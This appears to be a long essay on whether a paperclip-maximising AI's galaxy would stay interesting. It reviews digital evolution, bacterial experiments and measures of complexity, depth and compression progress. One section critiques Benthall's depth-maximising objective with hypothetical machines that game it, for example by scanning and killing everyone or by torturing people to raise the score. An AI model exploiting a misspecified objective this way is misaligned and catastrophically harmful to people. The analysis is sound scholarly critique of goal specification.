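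These worlds give Arun an excellent example of a rich history with a barren goal, but their later history is less encouraging. When the settings favoured small programs, the programs in every run shrank to a minimum size and got no smaller. In the best run that Ray (1995) reports in *Evolutionary Optimization*, the programs got down to 22 instructions and needed 146 processor cycles to reproduce, compared with 839 for the ancestor. In other runs, they stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions. The programs improved fastest when mutations affected one individual in four per generation, but the community was most diverse at one in eight or one in sixteen. At one in two, the community often died out.

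Ray also ran Tierra without any built-in advantage for small programs. Programs of around 80 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions of running time, then suddenly gave way to programs of 400 to 800. Russell Standish's *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* reports a similar run of six billion instructions, in which he identified 26 types of program that behaved differently. By the dates he gives, 17 of them had appeared within the first 7% of the run. The other nine arrived after a gap of two billion instructions, so new types became rarer but did not stop appearing. Some programs grew to 526 instructions, but counting only code that affects behaviour, none of the 26 types was more complex than the ancestor.

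Standish concluded that Tierra and its relative Avida start with great diversity and then "peter out". Avida's designers made complexity rise by rewarding programs for solving a series of arithmetical problems, but they had to supply the problems themselves. A later paper, *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, again found no open-ended growth, but suggested measuring whole ecosystems. Ecosystems on Earth have clearly become more complex over the last 540 million years, but there is little clear evidence that individual organisms have.

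### Bacteria that keep improving

The biologist Richard Lenski's experiment with the gut bacterium *E. coli* gives more support to the optimists. According to *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, it began in 1988 with twelve populations from a single ancestral strain. Every day the experimenters move 1% of each population to fresh food, and the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven generations. They also freeze samples every 500 generations so they can thaw old bacteria and let them compete with new ones.

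*Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a review, reports that populations of bacteria were still adapting after 61,500 generations in an unchanging environment. It remarks that a biologist of twenty years earlier might have expected their fitness to peak after a few thousand. Bacteria also unexpectedly evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which was in the flask only as a buffer. If improvements remain in such a simple environment after 61,500 generations, perhaps an AI optimising a galaxy would never run out of them.

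*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) models fitness gains with a power law, in which fitness has no ceiling but rises more and more slowly. If fitness rises with the tenth root of time, each tenfold increase in time raises it by 26%. A 26% gain that takes nine years starting from year 1 would therefore take nine billion years starting from year one billion.

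Fitness in this experiment also means success against the ancestor in a shared flask. *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved bacteria yield fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows alone, so part of the improvement may be in the ability to compete, which an agent without rivals doesn't need. Bacteria also improve through random mutation, so an intelligent designer might reach the same limits much sooner.

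### Problems without a final answer

Mathematics, at least, can't run out. A problem is undecidable if no single procedure gives the right answer in every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. In the 2022 thread, one commenter suggested that if any undecidable problems matter for filling the universe with paperclips, an optimal maximiser will always have interesting mathematics to do.

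Undecidability guarantees that some questions will remain open however clever the agent becomes, but it doesn't show that the agent has any reason to answer them. The participant who thought perfect play dull asked how often the agent would meet an undecidable problem in practice, and how often it would still meet one after trying to avoid them. For example, an engineer who can't prove that a control program will never freeze can add a timer that restarts it, or use a simpler program that is easy to check.

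The halting problem is decidable for a machine with a fixed amount of memory, because the machine must eventually stop or return to an earlier state. With 300 bits of memory, this happens within 2^300 steps, or about 10^90. A simple procedure would find the answer, but no computer could run it for long enough. Size is therefore a more realistic obstacle than undecidability. A complete table for chess would need about 10^44 or 10^45 entries, roughly one for each paperclip in the converted galaxy, and one for full-sized Go would need about 10^170. Perfect Go may be out of reach for any physical agent. If so, the agent would never reach the narrow tip of the spinning top, but it would still stop improving once the next improvement wasn't worth the resources.

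Zoellner proposed sorting games by whether perfect play is interesting, as in the Busy Beaver game, or boring, as in tic-tac-toe. In Busy Beaver, the player looks for the program of a given size that runs longest before it stops. No algorithm can find the answer for every size, so a player who moves up through the sizes will keep needing new ideas. But a game can lack a best strategy and still be dull. For example, if the winner is whoever names the larger number, any answer loses to a larger one.

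### How long would it last?

How long the interesting phase lasts depends mainly on whether technology has a limit, how long messages take, how faithfully the machines copy their goal, and whether there are rivals. As a rough estimate, suppose the paperclips in the Milky Way last ten billion years. If the agent is alone, copies itself perfectly and soon learns all the useful technology, the interesting phase lasts at most as long as the conquest, which takes about a million years, or 0.01% of the total. If only the invention of the technology is interesting, and that takes a thousand years, the share is 0.00001%.

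A paperclip maximiser probably faces a limit on how much it can improve. If a factory already turns 99% of its raw material into paperclips, no discovery can raise its output by more than about 1%. If technology kept improving indefinitely, like the bacteria in the power-law example, research could continue for the whole ten billion years, but the last nine billion would bring an improvement of only 26%.

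Messages take about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so distant regions might go on using different designs for that long after the last discovery, but this is only 0.001% of the ten billion years. Between galaxies billions of light years apart, the delay could take up a large part of that time, and some galaxies will never be able to compare designs because the expansion of the universe is separating them. Each might settle on a different design, as the runs of Tierra settled at 22, 27 or 30 instructions. There would then be some variety between galaxies, but each galaxy would be repetitive.

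If copying is unreliable, selection might take over. A reader of *The Last Paperclip* expected this to happen once the probes began dismantling one another, because those that cared most about survival would kill the rest. The commenter who cited Tierra replied that selection needs many generations and plenty of inherited errors, and that the probes might have neither. Suppose one machine in a trillion has a fault that makes it multiply 1% faster per generation. Its descendants would need about 2,800 generations to be as numerous as all the others combined. Filling a hundred billion star systems takes only 37 doublings, which would be far too few. But if each probe travels ten light years before building the next, a line of descent that crosses the galaxy goes through 10,000 generations, which might be enough.

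Error checking would probably prevent this anyway. If each machine compares its code with a 256-bit checksum, a random error has about one chance in 10^77 of getting through, so the check would almost certainly catch all of even 10^40 faulty copies. But checksums protect only stored code, so machines that keep learning could still come to disagree, as the factions in Zoellner's story do.

Even if selection did take over, it might not produce anything like life on Earth. Earth is our only example of selection producing complex life, and as Standish notes, we were bound to find ourselves on a planet where complexity had increased, however rarely that happens. Even here, individual organisms stayed much the same for the first two billion years, about half the history of life. The interesting share could therefore be anywhere from nearly nothing to about half, and perhaps more if simple organisms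 count.

Rivals could make the most difference. Ray started a run of Tierra with 20 sizes of program and no mutation, and only eight sizes survived. When he repeated it with one parasite added, 16 survived, counting the parasite. A lasting contest between equals might keep an AI inventive for the whole ten billion years. But the commenter on perfect play expected any balance between A and D to collapse almost at once. If one side's forces grow 1% faster than the other's each century, they will be a thousand times larger after about 70,000 years, which is 0.0007% of the ten billion. If defence is so much easier than attack that neither side can win, the two might stop fighting and just guard a border.

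Zoellner admitted he had cheated by giving D a head start, which let it flee from A for ever. He thought the real answer depended on how common intelligent life is. If other civilisations occupy most of the space A can reach, A will have to stay intelligent to deal with them. In the story, A meets a trillion alien races and exterminates them all.

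## Can interestingness be measured in the object itself?

People usually rely on taste to judge whether perfect chess or the conquest of a galaxy is interesting. A formula that calculated a number for interestingness from a full description of an object would make their judgement unnecessary. In *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a question that seems to call for such a formula. The physicist Sean Carroll asked at a conference why the "interestingness" of physical systems appears to rise, peak and then fall, while their entropy only rises.

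Anything can be described in detail by a string of bits, so we can test the candidate formulas on strings. We can use three, each a million bits long. The first is all zeros, and the second records a million flips of a fair coin. The third comes from a cellular automaton, a set of cells that all change colour by one fixed rule. Charles Bennett's *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) gives an example in which the cells form a row. Each cell next takes the colour it had one step ago, unless exactly two of its four nearest neighbours (two on each side) are black, in which case it takes the opposite of that colour. When the starting pattern is regular except for one defect, this rule produces a wake that grows larger and more intricate. To make the third string, we put 1,000 such cells in a ring, run them for a billion steps, and write down the last thousand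 rows.

Most people would probably find the automaton more interesting than the zeros or the coin flips, so a good measure should put it first.

### Why noise gets the top score

Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable a source is. If a source produces each output x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over all outputs x

One flip of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, so a million flips have a million bits. A source that can produce only zeros has an entropy of 0, and so does the automaton, because its rule is deterministic. Shannon entropy therefore ranks the coin flips highest and can't distinguish the other two. It is a property of the source, not the string. If a fair coin landed on tails a million times in a row, the string would be all zeros, but the source would still have an entropy of a million bits.

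Kolmogorov complexity does apply to a single string. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. (Changing the programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages.) A few dozen bits are enough for a loop that prints a million zeros. The automaton's program must also include the rule, the starting pattern and the number of steps, which might take 500 bits. But a program for the coin flips almost certainly can't be much shorter than the list itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of this length. Fewer than one in a million of these strings have a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string. K is therefore about two thousand times as high for the coin flips as for the automaton.

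Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity (K) in general, since that would solve the halting problem, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit. Studies that compress cellular automata have the same difficulty as K, which is that noise scores highest. *Frequency-Histogram Coarse Graining in Elementary Cellular Automata and 2D CA* (2025) notes that random or chaotic states compress least, while complex localised patterns fall in between.

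In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) want a measure that is low for both simple and random objects, and high only for objects that are neither. Giving the highest scores to moderately compressible strings doesn't achieve this. A reader of Aaronson's blog post of the same title suggested something close to n/(n − 2K(x)) for a string of n bits. Aaronson replied that this score becomes infinite for a string whose first half is random and whose second half is all zeros. Neither half is interesting, and joining them doesn't make the whole interesting. If slightly more of the string is random, the score turns negative.

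### Separating structure from noise

Sophistication, an idea that goes back to Kolmogorov himself, splits the description of a string into two parts. The first part describes a set S of strings that share the structure of x. The second says which member of the set x is, which takes log₂|S| bits if the set has |S| members. Only the first part counts:

soph(x) = the smallest K(S) for which x is in S and K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c

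The condition means that the two parts together must be almost as short as the shortest program, with a small allowance c.

Suppose a biased coin gives exactly 100,000 heads in a million flips. S can be the set of all million-bit strings with exactly 100,000 ones. Describing this set takes a few dozen bits, and picking out the right member takes another 469,000 or so. K(x) is then about 469,000 bits, but the sophistication is only a few dozen, because everything else is noise. For a fair coin, S can be the set of all million-bit strings. Coin flips therefore rank highest by K(x) but level with the zeros by sophistication.

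The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed effective complexity in 1996 to do much the same job with probabilities. They describe an object by a probability distribution E under which it would be a typical outcome, and add up the total information:

K(E) + H(E)

K(E) is the length of the shortest description of the distribution E, and H(E) is its Shannon entropy. The effective complexity is the smallest K(E) among the distributions that keep K(E) + H(E) close to its minimum. For the biased coin, E is the distribution in which heads come up 10% of the time, so K(E) is again a few dozen bits and H(E) is 469,000 bits. Someone also has to decide which features of the object the distribution must preserve. A botanist and a printer could assign different effective complexities to the same photograph of a fern, because the botanist cares about the leaf and the printer cares about the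 grain of the paper.

Both measures handle noise, but they give the automaton a very low score. A 500-bit program produces the whole string, so we can let S contain only that string, and the sophistication is then at most about 500 bits out of a possible million. Aaronson and colleagues show that the same holds for nearly everything a short program produces, even if the program makes random choices. If the laws of physics and the state of the early universe would fit into a short program, the universe as a whole has always had low sophistication, and it still would after an optimiser had turned it into paperclips.

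Highly sophisticated strings exist, but the only known way to construct them relies on an unusual argument from logic. A slightly larger allowance c can also reduce a string's sophistication from nearly the string's full length to almost nothing. Sophistication is even harder to estimate than K, because one must search through the possible sets and through the ways of picking x out of each. Limiting the programs' running time would avoid the argument about short programs, but Aaronson and colleagues knew of no efficient way to approximate that version either.

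### How long the pattern took to make

Bennett's logical depth (1988) measures time instead of bits. Roughly, a string's depth is the running time of the shortest program that produces it. Bennett treats that program as the most plausible explanation of the string, so its running time represents the length of the string's most plausible history.

In his exact definition, a string is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could be shortened by at least s bits. The automaton's 500-bit program must update 1,000 cells a billion times, or 10^12 updates in total. Suppose that no shortcut exists. A faster program could store the first two of the thousand rows, which determine all the others, and would then need only about a million updates. But storing those two rows takes 2,000 bits. The fast program would be about 2,400 bits long, and about 1,900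 of these are unnecessary, because the slow program generates the same rows without storing them. The string is therefore 10^12-deep with 1,900 bits of significance. Someone who preferred the fast program as an explanation would have to accept a coincidence with a probability of about one in 2^1,900.

The zeros and the coin flips both have short histories, because a program can print either of them in about a million steps. Depth is the only one of these measures that puts the automaton clearly first:

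| Measure | All zeros | Coin flips | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy of the source | 0 | 1,000,000 bits | 0 |
| Kolmogorov complexity | a few dozen bits | about 1,000,000 bits | about 500 bits |
| Sophistication or effective complexity | a few dozen bits at most | a few dozen bits at most | about 500 bits at most |
| Logical depth | about 10^6 steps | about 10^6 steps | about 10^12 steps |

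Depth also obeys what Bennett calls the slow growth law: a fast process is very unlikely to turn shallow objects into deep ones. A flask of sterile broth won't produce bacteria overnight, although the second law of thermodynamics allows it. Once a single bacterium gets in, the flask is already deep, and its billions of descendants hardly add to that depth. Depth doesn't depend on how much chance went into an object. If someone could rerun the Earth's history with a simple pseudorandom program supplying every accident, the resulting organisms would have very low Kolmogorov complexity but about the same depth as the organisms that exist now.

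This gives a possible answer to Carroll's question. The automaton's depth rises at first because its history gets longer. But two rows of 1,000 cells have only 2^2,000 possible states. If the automaton ran for about that many steps, writing down the number of steps would take around 2,000 bits. The slow program would then be no shorter than a quick one that stores the two rows, so the string would no longer contain evidence of the long history that produced it.

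Aaronson and colleagues rightly object that intricate patterns don't always take long to make. The *first* thousand rows of the same automaton need only about a million updates, so they are about as shallow as the coin flips, however intricate they look. Depth is also hard to determine. Bennett notes that proving a string deep takes exponential effort, and that nobody can prove a string shallow.

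Depth has a further drawback as a measure of whole universes, because copying an object barely changes its depth. A galaxy of 10^44 identical paperclips is about as deep as one paperclip, which seems right. But a small fragment can also be as deep as the system it came from. If the optimiser's archive of physics took an enormous computation to produce, the whole galaxy would be at least about as deep as the archive, even if the archive made up only a billionth of its mass. Filling the rest of the galaxy with copies of the archive would add almost no depth. A single paperclip might be deep as well, if its exact shape came from a long search that no short and fast program could replace. Depth can therefore show that something in a universe has a long history, but it doesn't measure how much of the universe has one or whether anyone would enjoy looking at it.

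### Cream in coffee

Neither sophistication nor depth gives a practical way to measure a picture. Aaronson and colleagues therefore chose a cruder measure, apparent complexity, which is the entropy or Kolmogorov complexity of an object after someone has smoothed out the fine detail:

apparent complexity of x = K(f(x)), where f is the smoothing

Their test case was a cup of coffee with cream on top. Before anyone stirs it, the cup is easy to describe as a layer of cream over a layer of coffee. It is also easy to describe once fully mixed. In between, a description would have to include every swirl.

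The model cup is a square grid with n cells on each side. The top half starts full of cream and the bottom half full of coffee. At each step, the program picks a neighbouring pair of cells with different contents and swaps them. In a simpler version, the cream particles don't affect one another. Each one moves one cell in a random direction at each step, and several can share a cell.

To smooth the picture, the researchers replaced each cell's value with the average over a small square around it. They then rounded each average to one of three levels (mostly coffee, mixed or mostly cream). They compressed the result with gzip, a file-compression program, and used the compressed size as their estimate of complexity. To estimate entropy, they used the compressed size of the original, unsmoothed grid.

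In both versions, entropy climbed while complexity rose and then fell. Peak complexity grew in proportion to the cup's width, n, and maximum entropy grew in proportion to n².

But rounding can create false patterns. Where the cream shades gradually into the coffee, some row of cells will lie on the border between two levels, and tiny fluctuations will push its cells to one side or the other at random. The file then records a ragged line that reflects no real structure. To remove such lines, the researchers used seven levels instead of three and changed any cell within one level of its row's majority to match that majority.

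In the simpler version, this correction removed the rise in complexity. Aaronson and colleagues also proved that this should happen if the squares used for smoothing are large enough. After t steps on a grid n cells wide, the smoothed picture will almost certainly contain at most about log₂ n + log₂ t bits, plus a constant. For a grid 1,000 cells wide after a million steps, that is about 30 bits plus the constant. The random movements average out so well that anyone who knows n and t can calculate the shade of every row. In the version with swapping, the rise remained after the correction, and the researchers took this as evidence of real structure.

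A few days after the paper went online, the probability theorist Brent Werness found a serious mistake, as Aaronson explained in an update to his blog post. A 2009 theorem of Liggett's implies that complexity stays low in the swapping version too, so the apparent rise was probably another rounding error. Aaronson still defended the measure and the general idea of a rise and fall, but called the automaton a bad choice of model, because particles that only bump into each other at random don't produce the tendrils that make real coffee hard to describe. He hoped to prove the result for a tendril whose tip wanders through the coffee and leaves cream behind. In a 2025 episode of his podcast *Mindscape*, Carroll said the paper was still unpublished after about ten years.

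The coffee automaton therefore doesn't demonstrate the intended effect, though other systems may. Carroll suggests photographing a real cup with a phone, and says the half-mixed picture will make the largest file. He and Aaronson also liked a reader's example of a magnet. At very low temperatures its atoms all point the same way, and at high temperatures they point in random directions. At one critical temperature in between, they form patches of every size. Aaronson thought the apparent complexity at that temperature was almost certainly large, but he was judging by eye from a picture.

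*The information-theoretic complexity of differentiable functions* (2026) reports that apparent complexity behaved as expected in a model gas. The measure was roughly the number of uniform stretches in the smoothed gas, which started at 2, for a dense half and a thin half, and ended at 1. This is weaker support than it may seem, because the density levels ran from 12 down to 1, so a perfectly smooth slope between the two halves would contain up to twelve stretches without any swirls.

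Apparent complexity also depends on who chooses the smoothing. Aaronson and colleagues themselves worry that a blur adapted to human eyes would only measure something about human eyes. They answer that physics suggests a natural choice. Forces act between neighbouring particles, and large features are easier to observe than small ones, so it makes sense to average over neighbouring cells. This is a good reason, but it doesn't determine how many neighbours to include. A library has no apparent complexity if the blur is wider than the building. A map of the Milky Way with a resolution of one light year would show no trace of the optimiser's archive or of life on Earth today.

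Carroll accepts that the answer depends on the smoothing. He can assign a number to the coffee cup but not to the universe, because interesting things happen there on a far wider range of scales. For the same reason, he can't say whether the universe has passed its peak. Star formation was fastest about four billion years after the Big Bang, but life and technology may count for more than stars.

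Light-cone complexity, a measure by Shalizi and colleagues that Aaronson's paper also discusses, needs no smoothing. It counts how many bits of information a point's past gives about its future. But it requires a whole history, not just an object, and it can be misleading when little happens. If only one particle moved at each step in a fully mixed cup, the past would predict the future almost perfectly, so the featureless cup would get a high score.

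Another way to choose a measure is to ask people. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) used a complexity score to pick the 100 most promising of 3,600 automata. The score had earlier matched the results of a user study on which automata people find interesting. A computer can apply the score without anyone looking at the automata, but the reason to trust it is that it agreed with people's judgments.

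### Depth as a goal

A measure can sort strings and coffee cups sensibly and still make a terrible goal. In *Proposal*, a post on LessWrong, Sebastian Benthall asked what an all-powerful machine should maximise if it is not to end human history. He wanted a formula that didn't mention human values, and suggested

D(u/h) / D(u)

Here u is the universe, h is a record of human history so far, and D(u) is the logical depth of u. D(u/h) is the depth of u relative to h, meaning the running time of a near-shortest program that produces u when given h as input.

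Benthall hoped that the numerator would reward computation that builds on humanity, such as a continuing culture or many simulations of how history might go on. He included the denominator to penalise depth that had nothing to do with people. If the machine replaced everyone with a very fast solver of logic puzzles, D(u) would rise, so he expected the score to fall. He admitted that the formula might make the machine needlessly hostile to extraterrestrials.

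A commenter, Manfred, asked why the best universe should contain anyone who was actually living. The machine could make the neurons of a human brain fire in a pattern that encodes halting times, meaning how long each program runs before it stops, for every program that stops within a googolplex of steps (a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros). No general shortcut to such a list exists, so the brain would be extremely deep, but it would no longer be living a human life. Benthall replied that the list would raise D(u), and that his formula would penalise the list.

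The formula would reward it. Suppose that depths simply add up, as Benthall assumed for the sake of argument. A universe takes 10^30 steps to compute from scratch, and a record of human history saves a tenth of the work. D(u/h) is 9 × 10^29, and the score is 0.9. Adding a list of halting times that takes 10^33 steps to compute, with or without the record, increases the numerator and denominator by the same amount and raises the score to about 0.9999. The formula gives lower scores to universes that depend more on human history, and a universe with no trace of humanity scores 1 because the record saves no work.

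Scores can go far above 1, although Benthall thought they couldn't. Suppose the million coin flips are part of human history, and a new string has a 1 wherever they differ from the million bits from the automaton and a 0 wherever they match. This string looks like pure noise, and without the record of history the best program just prints it, in about a million steps. With the record, a much shorter program can produce it by running the automaton for 10^12 updates and combining the output with the coin flips. The score is 10^12 divided by 10^6, or a million.

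Bennett points out that two shallow strings can be deep relative to each other in this way. Manfred made the same point with an example involving two spies and a secret key. Benthall answered that human history is deep and not random. But the objection only requires history to contain some random stretches, and it contains plenty, such as past lottery results. A machine that followed Benthall's formula might therefore use old lottery numbers as a key and fill the universe with encrypted data that looks like static.

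Benthall conceded that the futures people like best would probably score fairly high but not highest, and fell back on the weaker claim that his machine would at least not threaten human existence. Later he wrote that something was seriously wrong with his formulas, and that the idea needed a toy model and a proof. He tried several replacements, including D(u) − D(u/h), the amount of work that human history saves, which he recognised as more or less the opposite of his original proposal.

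This version rewards universes that derive something from us. But by Benthall's reasoning, the difference can't be much larger than D(h), the depth of human history, and a universe reaches that level once it contains a complete copy of the record. Another commenter had asked why the machine wouldn't scan everyone's brain, store the data on a secure hard drive, and kill every living person. A galaxy of paperclips containing that hard drive would score close to the maximum. Benthall was willing to count such a safe store as keeping humanity in existence, and compared it to freezing the ill until someone finds a cure. Most of the people stored there would probably disagree, especially if nobody ever planned to revive them.

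One critic compared the formula to a machine that sends out flying cameras to count smiling people. That machine would also give our favourite futures a high score, but it would give some other future a higher one. The critic added that the formula gives no reason to prefer a world where someone avoids stubbing their toe. Benthall replied, reasonably, that he was trying to save humanity, not prevent stubbed toes. The critic's more serious objection was that people might produce more depth when in pain, because pain made them think frantically. A machine maximising the formula would then get a high score by creating many people and torturing them, even though humanity would survive, as Benthall wanted.

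Something that nobody would want can score high and still be interesting in the literal sense. Mathematicians would love to see Manfred's list. For example, it would show whether a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes stops within a googolplex of steps. If it did, Goldbach's conjecture would be false. The example is horrible because the machine stored the list in a brain, but depth is the same whether the list is in a brain or on a disk.

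These cases don't show that depth is a bad way to describe bacteria or automata, which nobody has designed to score well. In nature, great depth usually comes from evolution, so it tends to accompany living things, and sometimes memory and culture. A machine built to maximise depth would keep living things only if they were the most efficient way to produce it.

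## Can interestingness be measured by what an observer learns?

Logical depth gives the automaton's string the same score no matter who looks at it. But a person who had watched that automaton for years would probably be bored with it, and a mouse would never have found it interesting. Another family of definitions accounts for such differences by treating an object as interesting to an observer for as long as the observer can still learn from it. Yudkowsky's early suggestion that an activity becomes boring once there is nothing new to learn from it is an informal version of this idea.

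The observer may be a person, an animal or a program. It only needs a model that assigns probabilities to what it might see next and a way to improve that model with experience.

### Why static is boring

The simplest of these definitions equates interest with prediction error. If the model gave probability p(x) to what the observer then saw, the observer's surprise is

−log₂ p(x)

An event with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 carries 10. An agent that seeks out surprise will leave a dark room, because it soon predicts the darkness perfectly. But it will stay for ever in front of a television showing static. If the screen has 1,000 pixels, each black or white at random, every frame carries 1,000 bits of surprise, and watching doesn't make the next frame easier to predict. An agent that seeks out whatever it has seen least often will stay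 too, because there are 2^1,000 possible frames and it will practically never see the same one twice.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, argued that the dark room and the static are boring for the same reason, which is that neither leaves the observer anything to learn. Information gain captures this by measuring how far an observation changes the observer's beliefs. The observer starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a probability P(h), and revises it to P(h | x) after seeing x:

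information gain = Σ P(h | x) log₂ [P(h | x) / P(h)], summed over all hypotheses h

For example, suppose someone thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides. If the first flip lands heads, the probability that it has two heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the information gain is about 0.08 bits. If it lands tails, they know the coin is fair, and the gain is 1 bit. Every flip after that still carries 1 bit of surprise, but the information gain is zero because they have nothing left to learn about the coin.

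Information gain depends on which hypotheses the observer started with. Someone certain that a coin was fair would gain nothing from seeing a hundred heads in a row.

### The bits an observer saves

Schmidhuber's own measure is compression progress. His observer stores everything it has seen and keeps looking for shorter ways to describe it. Newton's law of gravity, for instance, let people describe every falling apple with far fewer bits. Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to an observer who can describe it briefly, and interesting while the description is still getting shorter. Interestingness, I, is therefore the rate at which beauty, B, increases:

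I(D, O(t)) ∝ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t

Here D is the data and O(t) is the state of the observer at time t. When an observer learns in jumps, it is easier to count the bits that each discovery saves:

compression progress = bits needed before − bits needed after

The count should include the bits that describe the observer's model. Otherwise an observer could appear to make progress by copying the data into the model.

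We can test this measure on the million zeros, the million coin flips and the million bits from the automaton. The observer already knows how to describe a run of identical symbols, but has not yet discovered the automaton's rule.

| String | Bits needed before | Bits needed after | Compression progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | a few dozen | a few dozen | 0 |
| Coin flips | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | 0 |
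| Automaton | about 1,000,000 | about 2,400 | about 997,600 |

The observer who has found the rule needs to store only the rule and the first two rows. After that, the automaton is nearly as boring as the zeros. The slow 500-bit program would save another 1,900 bits, but Schmidhuber's observer would lose interest if it could save bits with less computation somewhere else.

Schmidhuber deliberately leaves out other kinds of pleasure. A hot bath on a cold day feels lovely, but it isn't beautiful or interesting in his sense. Defining "interesting" by compression progress therefore separates it from "good" more clearly than ordinary speech does.

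By this measure, as by logical depth, the converted galaxy's 10^44 paperclips are barely more interesting than one. The archive of physics would give a human visitor enormous compression progress, but the only observer there is the optimiser. It made all those discoveries itself, so the archive would give it no compression progress and would therefore be boring to it.

### Guessing how much is left to learn

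An observer can measure its compression progress only after learning, but people usually call something interesting earlier, when they suspect it holds more than they have found. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, therefore define interestingness as the compression progress an observer can expect in the future, and ask whether past progress helps predict it.

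The observer's compressed memory and the new object are joined into a single string, x. This matters because an object that is useless alone can still help explain what the observer already knows. A stone with the same text in a known and an unknown script might be hard to compress, but it could shorten the description of every other inscription in the unknown script.

The learning then appears as a curve of K^r(x) against r, where K^r(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within r steps, or Kolmogorov complexity with a time limit. As r increases, K^r(x) stays level or drops, and each drop is a breakthrough that the observer could make with that much computing. For the automaton's string, the curve starts at about a million bits, when there is only time to print the string. It falls to 2,400 bits within a few million steps, stays there until about 10^12 steps, and then falls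 to 500.

Now suppose that an observer has seen only the early part of such a curve. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that the chance of another drop depends mainly on how long ago the last one happened:

P(another drop) = 2^(−(t − m) + O(log n))

Here n is the length of the string, m marks the last drop, and t marks how far the observer has searched. The expected future progress has the same form. Every extra unit of stagnation halves it, so ten extra units divide it by about a thousand. The size and number of the earlier drops hardly matter by comparison. Many practical learning systems instead judge a task mainly by the size of the latest improvement.

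But t and m are measured in bits of complexity, so the theorem doesn't imply that the chance of a discovery halves every year. Converting t into running time requires the longest time that any t-bit program can run before stopping, which is the quantity sought in the Busy Beaver game. This time grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so one extra bit of stagnation can correspond to a vastly longer wait. The O(log n) term is also an unspecified correction of up to some fixed multiple of log n. For a million-bit string, log₂ n is about 20, so the formula could be wrong by a factor of a million or more, and it gives little guidance until the stagnation is much longer than 20 bits.

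The result also depends on a prior, an assumption about how likely each string was to turn up. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three priors by imagining a monkey at a keyboard. Under the length prior, the monkey types the string itself, so short strings are likely. Under the algorithmic prior, it types a program that generates the string, so strings with short programs are likely. The speed prior is similar but makes strings less likely if their programs take a long time to run.

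Suppose the best description so far has 1,000 bits and the observer has searched up to t = 200. If another drop occurs, the length prior predicts that it will save only about 2 bits. The algorithmic prior predicts a final description of around 600 bits, halfway between 1,000 and 200, which saves 400 bits. It also makes the drop about 800 times as likely. Together, these mean the observer can expect about 160,000 times as much progress under the algorithmic prior. Under the speed prior, the chance of another drop is practically zero, because the observer would almost certainly have found a shorter description by now if one existed. Herrmann and Schmidhuber attribute this result partly to the extreme running times in the theory.

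They also tested the idea with ordinary running times on three very different systems, each of which can in principle carry out any computation:

- 2-tag systems, which repeatedly delete the first two symbols of a string and add new ones at the end. The researchers ran about 120 million programs.
- Rule 110, a cellular automaton, on a ring of 512 cells, with about 34 million starting patterns.
- Brainfuck, a programming language with only eight instructions, of which they used seven. They ran about 2.3 billion programs, which were all the programs of up to 11 instructions.

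Many outputs were each produced by several programs with different lengths and running times, so the researchers could draw a curve for each of these outputs. In all three systems, the more steps had passed since an output's last drop, the less progress was still to come on average. The speed prior gave less pessimistic estimates than in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where even the fastest programs take a long time to run.

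This is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on one kind of computer. But the programs were tiny, and every run stopped at 100,000 steps. The data therefore miss any breakthrough that needed longer, which may make the later part of the decline look steeper than it is. The million-bit automaton is a clear exception, because its description gets no shorter between a few million steps and 10^12, and then loses most of its remaining length.

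In an earlier version of *Position*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) stressed that the result is sensitive to the assumed distribution of objects. They suspect that living things, the weather and some fractals keep yielding discoveries at one level after another. For objects like these, a long history of discovery might be a better sign of more to come than a recent one. So an optimiser that had discovered nothing for a million years would need some view about what kind of universe it lived in to tell whether to give up.

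### New, but still learnable

Some things go on producing new objects, as evolution and human technology do, and an observer may want to know whether they will ever become boring. Researchers call a system open-ended if it never stops producing interesting things. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give this a definition that doesn't contain the word "interesting". The system produces a sequence of objects, and the observer tries to predict object number T after seeing the first t. Its average error is E[ℓ(t, T)], where ℓ is the observer's own rule for scoring predictions. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

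- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, some later object T′ is harder to predict, so E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: a longer history always helps, so E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

A television showing static fails the novelty condition once the observer has learned that every pixel is random. If the television instead keeps switching at random between unrelated channels, each switch brings something new, but it fails the learnability condition because the observer can't use the old channels to predict the next one.

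Hughes and colleagues also say a system can be open-ended for a limited time. AdA, an agent trained on billions of possible tasks in a simulated world, kept acquiring abilities that a human observer would have found new, but levelled off after about a month. The conquest of the Milky Way might likewise be open-ended to a human observer for a limited time.

However, dull systems can also satisfy the definition. One example is a machine that picks a coin with a random bias and flips it once on the first day, twice on the second, and so on. An observer scores each prediction by the number of bits it needs to record that day's flips. Later days have more flips, which take more bits to record, so the novelty condition holds. Each day's flips also improve the observer's estimate of the bias, so the learnability condition holds. This observer would have to call the machine open-ended forever. An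 observer who scored the average error per flip would not, because later days would be no harder to predict.

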